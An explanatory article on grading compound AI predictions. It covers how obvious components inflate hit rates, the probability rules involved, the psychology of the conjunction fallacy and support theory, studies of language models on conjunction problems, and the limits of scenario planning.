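# How to score AI predictions that have several parts

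## What goes wrong when a prediction with several parts gets one grade?

A compound prediction contains two or more claims, for instance that A will happen and that A will cause B. Many published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take this form. A forecaster may write that AI companies will spend more on computing next year, that their systems will improve, and that one of those systems will help someone build a biological weapon. Informed people already expect the first two, but few have a settled view on the third. If a reader later gives the whole forecast a single grade, the doubtful claim can get a respectable score because of the two safe ones.

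These grades matter because readers use a forecaster's record to decide which predictions about the future to believe. Nobody can check today whether AI will end most office work or kill everyone, so readers have to rely on how the forecaster did on smaller, earlier claims. The problem affects sceptical predictions as much as alarming or hopeful ones. For example, the forecast that chatbots will keep making factual errors, and that businesses will therefore abandon them, joins a safe claim to a doubtful one.

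### The basic terms

A component is a separately checkable claim inside a compound prediction. *AI predictions for 2027*, the scorecard of the annual State of AI Report, includes a 2025 forecast that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. The order is one component and the ruling is another. A conjunction is the claim that all the components come true. For example, "A Chinese laboratory takes first place on a major AI leaderboard and holds it for a year" is a conjunction, so it is false if the laboratory takes first place but loses it after a month.

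The baseline probability of a component is the probability that an informed person without the forecaster's special view would have given it at the time of the prediction. Sometimes there is a record of it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, gathered 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests) for a tournament on long-term risks. The superforecasters put the chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts in the field put it at 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two estimates differ almost fourfold, so a baseline is better treated as a range than as a single number. A component is speculative if informed people thought it unlikely, or had no settled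 view on it, when the forecaster made the prediction, and obvious if they already thought it very likely. The gold medal was speculative by either group's estimate.

It is essential that the baseline is dated and written down as a number. When the State of AI Report published its ten forecasts in 2025, a commentary in *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described them as mostly "matters of course", giving as an example the forecast that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's sales. A year later, the State of AI Report graded that forecast a miss and counted only two full hits among the ten. Even if a forecast seems obvious in advance to people who follow the field, that is weak evidence of a high baseline.

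Surprisal uses a baseline probability, p, to measure how much a correct prediction would have surprised people. It equals log(1/p), and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit. The Olympiad gold had a surprisal of about 5.4 bits on the superforecasters' figure and 3.5 bits on the experts'. A claim that people thought 95% likely has 0.07 bits. Marianne Freiberger explains why the formula uses a logarithm in *Information is surprise*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus. The simplest measure of surprise would be 1/p, but the probabilities of two unrelated events multiply, so their surprises would multiply too. Intuitively, the surprises should add up. Taking the logarithm makes them add, and gives an event that was certain to happen a surprisal of zero.

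The last term is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened, written P(B|A). It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), or the share of the futures containing A that also contain B. The Institute's June 2026 survey of its expert panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, contains both plain and conditional probabilities. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast gave a 25% probability that it happens by 2039. Because the 25% is conditional, the plain probability of AGI by 2039 is roughly 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%.

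### How the probabilities of the parts combine

The multiplication in the AGI example is the shortest case of the chain rule. For three components the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The textbook chapter *Conditional Probability* derives the multiplication rule by multiplying both sides of the definition of conditional probability by P(A), which gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step extends the rule to a third event, C, and further repetition extends it to any number of components. The order of the components doesn't change the answer, so a forecaster can start with whichever is easiest to estimate.

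Suppose a legislature has a 30% chance of passing a law that requires licences for large AI models. If it passes the law, the courts have an 80% chance of upholding it. If both things happen, there is a 25% chance that at least one company moves its training abroad to avoid the licence. The probability that all three happen is 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.25, or 6%. The 80% and 25% apply only if the earlier steps have happened. The courts can uphold the law only if it passes, so the chance today that they will uphold it is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. Someone who multiplied by 24% instead of 80% would count the 30% chance of passing the law twice.

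A conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts. Each new factor in the chain rule is a probability, so it is at most 1, and multiplying by it cannot raise the product. Every future in which the law passes and survives in court is also a future in which it passes, so passing and surviving cannot be more probable than passing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and point out that it holds even when the parts are not independent, that is, when the truth of one changes the probability of another.

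### Nine claims and one mark

Suppose a forecaster publishes nine claims about AI for the coming year. Eight are claims any reader of the news would accept, such as that the leading laboratories will release new models or that another publisher will sue over training data. Each of these has a baseline probability of 0.95. The ninth, that a national government will take control of a leading AI laboratory, has a baseline probability of 0.10. Assume that the nine are independent.

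At the end of the year a grader computes the hit rate, the share of components that came true, with each component counting equally. The forecaster should expect 8 × 0.95 + 0.10 = 7.7 hits out of nine, or 86%. The chance that all nine come true is 0.95⁸ × 0.10, or 6.6%.

| | Eight obvious components | One speculative component | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 7.6 | 0.1 | 7.7 |
| Chance that all come true | 66% | 10% | 6.6% |
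| Total surprisal | 0.59 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.91 bits |
| Share of surprisal | 15% | 85% | 100% |

The ninth component accounts for about 85% of the surprisal, so it contains almost everything the forecaster said beyond common knowledge. But a grader who counts hits gives it one ninth of the weight, the same as the claim about new models.

The 6.6% depends on the assumption of independence, but the 86% does not, because expected hits add up the same way however the components are related. If the eight obvious claims all followed from a single trend and came true or failed together, the chance of all nine coming true would be 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. Other patterns of dependence could lower it as far as zero, but none could raise it above 10%, because under the conjunction rule the whole forecast can't be more probable than its least likely part.

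### Three harms

The single grade inflates the forecaster's track record. A forecaster with no insight should expect the 86% hit rate in the example, because it comes entirely from baseline probabilities. The most likely result, with a chance of about 60%, is that the eight obvious claims come true and the ninth fails, which gives a hit rate of 89% to someone who was wrong about the only claim in dispute. Knowing enough about governments to put the true chance of the ninth claim at 50% would raise the expected hit rate only to 90%. Padding the prediction raises it more. A forecaster with no special knowledge can expect 91% by surrounding the speculative claim with nineteen obvious ones, and 95% by dropping the speculative claim altogether.

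Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) says that even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive when the questions are like whether the sun will rise, and recommends comparing forecasters on the same questions. State of AI Report likewise concedes that a forecaster who predicted nothing unusual would score well but tell readers nothing. Scorekeepers still have to decide how to grade a forecast that is partly right. Another of the report's 2025 forecasts was that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. The opposition became a campaign issue, but its effect on the results was still unknown when the report came out, and State of AI Report graded the forecast "partial". The more generous of its two hit rates counts a partial as half a hit, which is called half credit, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which part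 of the forecast was right.

A good grade can also make people more confident in claims that nobody has tested. This is the more serious form of credit transfer, which means giving one component credit or belief due to another. In the nine-part example, suppose the eight obvious claims have come true and the ninth is still open. The probability of the complete forecast has risen from 6.6% to 10%, which may look like confirmation. But the rise comes entirely from the eight obvious claims, and the probability of the ninth is still 10%.

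Readers can make the same mistake on a larger scale with longer scenarios. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed story in which the automation of programming leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its authors found most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 on pace. One of these described how companies train a model to follow a written document of goals and rules. The authors noted that this was already true when they published, and called it "an easy one". *AI 2027 Tracker*, an April 2026 post by another reviewer, counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. A correct description of how companies trained models in 2025 gives a reader very little reason to expect superintelligence in 2027. Evidence about the speed of progress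 is more relevant, because the later events in the story depend on it. The authors put measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and use this to revise their dates. Success on one component can justify more belief in another when something connects them. The harm arises when readers rely on a shared grade instead of such a connection.

The remaining harm can occur as soon as a forecast appears, before anyone grades it. A detailed story can feel more probable than a bare claim, although each added detail can only lower its probability. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1%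 for the earthquake and flood together, which violates the conjunction rule. A forecast of the form "A happens and causes B" has the same structure, so people tend to believe it more than they should, even before any of its obvious parts have come true.

### The opposite error

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories can overcorrect by dividing a claim into so many steps that it looks impossible. Twenty steps at 90% each multiply to 12%, though few people would think 90% too low for any single step. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky cites an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied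 a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the chance on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky allows that a low probability might have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to the method. Someone estimating the fifth stage has to assume that Trump has already won the first four, in which case he is a much stronger candidate than he seemed at the start. Not raising the estimate to reflect this is the same mistake as using 24% for the court ruling in the licensing example. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they list steps that aren't necessary, and that they avoid probabilities close to 1. The chain rule is sound, but people make these mistakes in choosing the numbers and steps to put into it.

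Such choices affect even the small nine-part forecast. If the eight obvious components each deserved a probability of 0.99 and a cautious analyst rounded them down to 0.95, the chance of all nine coming true would fall from 9.2% to 6.6%, even though nobody had learned anything about governments and laboratories. Because the same eight claims raise the hit rate and lower the chance of all nine, a supporter of the forecaster can cite the 86% hit rate and an opponent can cite the 6.6%, although they disagree only about one claim with a baseline probability of 10%.

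## Why does adding detail make a prediction feel more likely?

The flood and earthquake estimates come from a project in which Tversky and Kahneman tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. Students, physicians and professional forecasters all judged some conjunctions to be more probable than one of their components, an error Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. Critics replied that many of these people understood probability well enough but had misread the question. The dispute affects how much readers of AI forecasts need to guard against the error.

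### The forecasting experiments

Tversky and Kahneman gave several problems, including the flood problem, to 245 students at the University of British Columbia in April 1982. The students chose a probability for each event from nine categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Each student saw only one version of a problem, either the outcome alone or the outcome with a scenario leading to it.

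Students might do badly because they rarely forecast anything. In July 1982 the psychologists ran the same kind of test on 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Another question was about American oil consumption. The table gives the geometric mean of the estimates.

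| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with added detail | Estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% | 1.4 |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% | 1.6 |

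Under the conjunction rule, anyone who gives the invasion and the break together 0.47% has to give the break at least that much, but the forecasters who judged only the break gave it less than a third of that. The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. The scenario may have made the forecasters who read it too confident, or those who judged only the break may have failed to think of Poland.

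Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, this design also rules out one possible misreading. People who see both statements might take the shorter one to mean a break in relations without an invasion, but people who see only the shorter one have no reason to.

### Linda, Borg and the physicians

In the best-known problem, participants do see both statements. They read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be right.

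The psychologists then tried to make the correct answer more obvious. They reworded the first statement to say explicitly that it covered both feminist and non-feminist bank tellers, but 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher. They showed another 58 students a correct argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and a second argument, that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument convinced 65% of them. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. Among doctoral students in decision science, 85% made the error when the two statements were in a list of eight. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated only those two statements, 36% made it.

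Expertise in the subject didn't help either. In another study, 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient was a woman with a blood clot in her lung, for which shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers asked, 60 of 62 physicians said they had not assumed that the unusual symptom was the patient's only one.

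The tennis problem is closer to a forecast. In October 1980, shortly after Björn Borg won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people in Oregon imagined that he had reached the 1981 final and ranked four possible results by likelihood. 72% of them thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Winning fitted what they knew of Borg, so adding it made an otherwise uncharacteristic result seem more likely.

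### What makes a detail persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda and Borg results by representativeness. People judge how probable an outcome is by how closely it matches their picture of a person or situation. Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller. When the researchers described Linda only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

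Many forecasts describe no character for a detail to match, but a detail can still make them feel more likely if it has a causal link to another part of the forecast. In one problem, a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random from the men of British Columbia. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers made the man over 55 a different person, Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29%. This change left the probability of each separate claim the same but removed the causal link between them.

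Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood, including that he was a drug addict. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above drug addiction, but 50% did so when the finding was that he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, even though this version excludes killings for any other reason. The psychologists found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely, and would not have come to mind unprompted. They suspect that the oil problem produced a smaller effect than the Poland problem because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

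They use conditional probability to explain how adding a cause raises the estimate. Judging how likely an effect is once its cause has happened is easier than judging how likely both are together. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a cyberattack will shut down an American power grid and lead Congress to license large AI models. A reader can easily imagine Congress acting after such an attack, so P(B|A), the probability of licensing given the attack, seems high. The reader should then multiply it by the probability of the attack, but may lower it too little. In a version of the health survey, students who estimated the share of men over 55 who had had heart attacks gave a mean of 59%. Students who made the conjunction error gave 45% for the share of all men who were over 55 and had had one. The answer to the easier question may have pulled the second group's estimates up, but the lower figure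 suggests that they had not simply confused the two questions.

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, make the idea of a good match more exact. They argue that people correctly judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim, but mistakenly give that judgment when asked how probable the claim is. Evidence supports, or confirms, a claim if it raises the claim's probability. Suppose that 2% of all women are bank tellers and 0.2% are feminist bank tellers, while among women who fit Linda's description the figures are 1% and 0.6%. The description halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and triples the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. The conjunction is still less probable, at 0.6% against 1%, but it is the claim that the description supports.

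Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) tested the account by separating how probable the added detail is from how strongly the evidence supports it. Katya Tentori's review chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, describes one of their problems. Participants learned that O. has a degree in violin performance, then picked the claim they thought most probable from three options: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give lessons, but a violin degree is evidence only for the lessons. Of the participants who wrongly chose a conjunction, 83% chose the one with the lessons. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers added that the person can ski, and 21% added that the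 person has a driving licence.

If this is right, obvious components do little to make a new forecast feel likely. Adding that laboratories will release new models to a prediction that a government will seize an AI laboratory is like adding the umbrella. A prediction that a government will seize a laboratory after a stolen model disables a port is more persuasive, although the theft is much less likely than the new models. Obvious components would do most of their harm later, when someone counts how many components came true.

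The evidence for the confirmation account is inconclusive. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025), a paper in *Thinking and Reasoning*, points out that the details with more support in these experiments were also more relevant to the conversation. Someone who has just heard about a violin degree expects to hear about music, not umbrellas. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of support from the effect of relevance, but under either explanation, a detail that fits the story is more persuasive than one that is merely likely.

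### Did people misunderstand the question?

The best-known criticism of the Linda problem also depends on relevance. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, note that "probable" can also mean plausible or believable in ordinary speech, and that listeners expect a speaker to tell them only what they need. If the question is about mathematical probability, Linda's description is useless, because the conjunction rule gives the answer whoever she is. A cooperative listener therefore looks for a meaning that makes the description useful, and may decide that the question is about which story is more believable.

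To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word "probability" in the Linda problem to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 15 of the 18 students had made the conjunction error. They then asked other participants how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 participants in one study, and 3 of 23 in another, gave a higher number for the conjunction than for bank tellers alone. When the researchers kept the 200 women but asked for probabilities, 16 of 24 participants rated the conjunction as more probable. They concluded that the word "probability" was responsible for much of the error.

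Tversky and Kahneman had already found that people make this error less often when they count people. In their health survey, 65% of students made the error when asked about percentages, and 25% did when asked about the number of men out of 100. But they thought counting helps people see that one group contains the other, which people can see only if they judge both groups. In 1996 they asked some students for the number of bank tellers and others for the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", and the average answer was again higher for the conjunction.

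Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups into a larger one, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Kahneman disagreed, and they designed three experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked each student how many of 100 people like Linda fit one phrase, which was "bank tellers", "bank tellers and feminists" or the less ambiguous "bank tellers and are feminists". In the first experiment, where students also judged an unrelated occupation, the average was 25 for bank tellers and 40 for each conjunction. In the second, without the unrelated occupation, the average was 21 for bank tellers, 30 for the ambiguous conjunction and 22 for the clearer one, as Hertwig had predicted. The third experiment added five unrelated items, and students again gave both conjunctions higher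 numbers than bank tellers. Kahneman argued that other items encourage people to compare descriptions by how well they fit, while a single item encourages them to analyse it.

A much larger replication supports Kahneman's view on the meaning of "and". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested 1,032 people online without unrelated items, the arrangement that had best supported Hertwig's view. The average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the ambiguous phrase and 19.6 for the clearer one. The error is real but depends on the story, because a second character, James, produced no effect. Participants thought that 18.4 of 100 people like James, a rebellious traveller from a bohemian family, are Republicans and about 15 are Republicans and artists.

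Other researchers have asked people to bet on events instead of judging which is more "probable", since someone who wants to win should bet on the more probable event however they interpret the word. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) found the error as common in bets as in ordinary probability questions. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004) reminded participants that both events had to happen for the bet to pay, and still found frequent errors. These studies used bets on future events, so they are closer to forecasting than the Linda problem is. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) used a procedure that Hertwig and others had designed to check how people read "and", and got results that contradicted Hertwig's. Misunderstanding therefore accounts for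 only part of the original error rate.

### How much of the effect survives

The strongest evidence that the effect can shrink comes from *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (2010). Charness, Karni and Levin gave the two-statement Linda question to 361 students in California. Some students worked alone, and others could talk in pairs or groups of three. Some could earn $4 by choosing the correct answer.

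| Version of the Linda question | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman: choice between two statements | 85% |
| Tversky and Kahneman: choice of a $10 bet | 56% |
| Tversky and Kahneman: graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |
| Hertwig and Gigerenzer: numbers out of 200 women | 0–13% |
| Charness and colleagues: alone, no reward | 58% |
| Charness and colleagues: alone, $4 reward | 33% |
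| Charness and colleagues: groups of three, $4 reward | 10% |

People who read a forecast usually see only the detailed version. The forecasting experiments and the 2021 replication match this situation better than the studies in the table, because different people judged the detailed and simpler versions. In the replication, the extra detail roughly doubled the estimate for Linda, and in the forecasting problems it multiplied the estimate by between 1.4 and 3.4. Charness and colleagues conclude that the conjunction fallacy is of no serious concern for economics, but in every row of the table, participants judged both the conjunction and its component.

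These ratios do not give a standard correction for detailed forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they acknowledge that the results can't show how common it is. The replication used character sketches, so it supports the Poland result only indirectly. Tentori's review estimates that, even after researchers control for misunderstandings, a suitable story can mislead people in more than half of their judgments. But James shows that not every story is suitable.

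The experiments suggest writing down the bare outcome and estimating it next to the detailed version as a simple precaution. In the health survey, first asking students for the share of men over 55 cut the error rate from 65% to 31%. Adding this question and also asking for numbers of men cut it to 11%.

### "Or" claims and "and" claims

The Poland experiment left open the possibility that the forecasters who judged the bare outcome were the ones who went wrong. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a reason to expect this. The theory holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

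P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking a description means listing the separate ways the event could happen. If A can happen through A₁ or A₂, then under the theory s(A) is at most s(A₁) + s(A₂), and usually less. The list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58%, but estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

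Suppose someone has to judge whether a large AI company will withdraw a model next year. The bare description of a withdrawal has a support of 2, and the description of the company keeping all its models has a support of 8, so the judged probability of a withdrawal is 2/10, or 20%. This probability can change even though the event stays the same. If a forecaster lists a security breach, a court order, a regulator's demand and dangerous behaviour by the model as possible causes, and the list doubles the support for a withdrawal to 4, the judged probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If a sceptic instead lists reasons why companies keep models on sale, and this raises the support for the company keeping all its models from 8 to 12, the judged probability falls to 2/14, or 14%.

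Extra detail can help or harm a judgment, depending on how the claim is put together. In an "or" claim, each listed possibility is another way for the claim to come true. Listing more of them may raise the estimate, which can correct for possibilities that were overlooked, as in fault trees (diagrams of the ways a system could fail). The new estimate may also be too high, because the estimates for many small possibilities can add up to more than 100%. In an "and" claim, each detail is another condition that has to hold, so the true probability falls even if the story becomes easier to imagine.

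A break in diplomatic relations is implicitly an "or" claim, because it could follow an invasion of Poland, a spying scandal, a clash at sea or something nobody had foreseen. The scenario included only one of these causes. If people thought of few causes when asked about a break alone, a break with one vivid cause could easily seem more probable than a break from any cause.

Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make a plan's success seem more likely than an equally probable failure, because success follows from a series of likely steps while failure can occur in many unlikely ways. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones succeed, has a 48% chance of success. Failure is slightly more likely, at 52%, but it is harder to imagine because each step will probably go well. A company's account of how its safety measures will contain a dangerous model can mislead readers in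 this way. Readers can also overestimate the probability of one AI catastrophe described in detail, and underestimate the probability of "some AI catastrophe" because they think of few ways it could happen.

Experiments have also tested "or" claims. An "or" claim can't be less probable than any of its parts, just as an "and" claim can't be more probable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer discuss a study by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter (1993) in which participants guessed where someone had written a letter about an English-speaking country with modern cities and wild animals. Although Holland is in Europe, 43% ranked Holland above Europe, and 37% did so when choosing bets. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that the letter is about a country, so people may have rejected "Europe" as too vague. This is plausible for the letter, but it doesn't explain numerical estimates like those for causes of death.

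### Language models

Researchers have given similar problems to language models, which some people now use to make and judge forecasts. The original Linda problem is a poor test because it appears in so many books and articles that a model may have memorized the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) therefore gave a model called Jev both the original problem and an edited version. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original and wrong in all 500 runs of the edited version, where it was also confident, giving the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%. These 500 errors are strong evidence that Jev fails on that wording, but because they all came from one problem, they provide little evidence of how often it would fail on others.

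A model that relies on memory can also answer incorrectly when an edit changes the correct answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) put the answer in Linda's description by adding that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. The paper presents the response of o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, as an example of material from a famous puzzle contaminating the answer to a simpler one.

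*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found a similar pattern across probability problems in general. Eight models averaged 96% on standard exercises but 59% on those with counterintuitive answers. Performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems, and by up to 34% when they added a misleading suggestion to the prompt.

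Models do much better in *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of bias in models' forecasts. On its English conjunction questions, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. Across ten languages, Haiku's rate ranged from 5% to 15%, while Sonnet and Gemini stayed at or below 5%. With only ten sets of questions in each language, differences this small mean little, but all the rates are far below the 85% failure rate among students on the Linda problem.

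A model can obey the conjunction rule and still give probabilities that are inconsistent in other ways. The same benchmark also checks whether estimates move steadily in the expected direction as a factor gets stronger. All five models, including the three that had made no conjunction errors, failed this check on 28% to 33% of the English items.

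## Should a scenario be judged as a forecast at all?

A scenario describes how the future could unfold, usually as a sequence of events. Many scenario writers would say that the conjunction rule doesn't count against them, because they never claimed that all the events would happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines a scenario as a coherent and plausible description of a possible future that "is not a forecast". *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), from the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, includes this definition. On this view, a grader who marks the parts of a scenario right or wrong has misunderstood it.

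This defence holds only if the authors did not mean the scenario as a forecast and readers can take in a detailed story without starting to expect it to happen.

### What scenario planning is for

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to make military planners think through how a nuclear war might begin and develop. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Its planners described a future of sharply higher oil prices to managers, and the 1973 oil crisis made the exercise famous. Paul Schoemaker, who later taught the method to managers, recommended it as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision.

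Planners in this tradition usually write several contrasting scenarios and give none of them a probability. They want a plan that would work in more than one future, and they worry that managers will prepare only for the scenario with the highest probability. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, call scenario planning a "non-forecasting method". They found that all existing forecasting methods, including expert judgment and prediction markets, have fundamental weaknesses in handling rare events with large effects. If no method gives a trustworthy probability for such an event, it may seem better not to assign one.

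Calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgment of its probability. A planner who picks four futures out of thousands has decided that they deserve more attention than the rest, and a manager who studies them for a day will form some idea of how likely they are.

### Futures that add up to 158%

In his 2005 book on expert political judgment, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing what happens to those private estimates. He asked experts for the probabilities of different futures for Canada, then had them imagine increasingly specific ways the country could break up. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. He ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy.

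Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when the possibilities exclude one another and cover every case. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). Support theory predicts this increase when people unpack a description into more specific possibilities.

According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the inflation was greater for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and it increased as the scenarios became more detailed. Specialists were more susceptible than well-informed outsiders. "Foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas, were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, even though foxes generally forecast better.

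Because of this unevenness, scaling the probabilities back to a total of 100% doesn't correct them. Suppose an expert starts with 70% for Canada staying together and 30% for a break-up. After the exercise, the expert gives 75% to staying together and a total of 83% to the various break-ups, which adds up to 158%. Dividing each number by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but a break-up now has a probability of 53%, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their contradictions, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise.

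It is less clear that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. Econlib notes that the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up more vivid was bound to look bad. The same exercise might have made experts on the Soviet Union more accurate in 1988. The 158% figure is stronger evidence, because it would have been wrong whatever happened to Canada.

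### Energy scenarios and RCP8.5

The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, a research group based at Carnegie Mellon University, sees the same problem in how people use energy projections. Some organisations publish them with careful warnings, but many users "promptly drop or ignore the cautionary language" and treat a projected path as a prediction. The center attributes part of the trouble to availability, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. It also cites a 2008 paper by Granger Morgan and David Keith, who argue that a detailed storyline makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome, so scenarios meant to widen people's view of the future can narrow it.

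Past energy forecasts were too narrow. Forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 of American energy consumption in 2000 mostly missed, and even the fairly wide ranges that some analysts gave did not contain the actual figure. Morgan's *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System* describes how the US government's energy forecasters repeatedly moved the year when China would overtake the United States in energy use earlier, and China overtook it even sooner. But people also give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate the length of the Panama Canal, which involves no storyline. These records therefore show that forecasters are overconfident, but the claim that storylines make them more so rests mainly on psychological experiments.

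There is one sound reason for not giving a scenario a probability. If a quantity such as electricity sales can vary continuously, any exact path has a probability of zero, because infinitely many other paths are almost identical to it. A range of paths can have a probability, however, so it makes sense to ask how likely sales are to double in thirty years. The Center notes that the developers of an earlier set of IPCC emissions scenarios gave several reasons for leaving out probabilities, but never this one. It would have excused them from giving probabilities to exact paths, but not to ranges of paths.

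RCP8.5 is a scenario that had no probability attached but came to be treated as an expectation. It is the highest of the four emissions pathways that climate modellers used for the IPCC's fifth assessment. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the climate system would be absorbing by 2100. Its developers built it as a high case among futures without climate policy, and it includes a very large increase in coal use. The Washington think tank AEI points out that assumptions about future energy use, including coal, strongly affect how much warming the models project.

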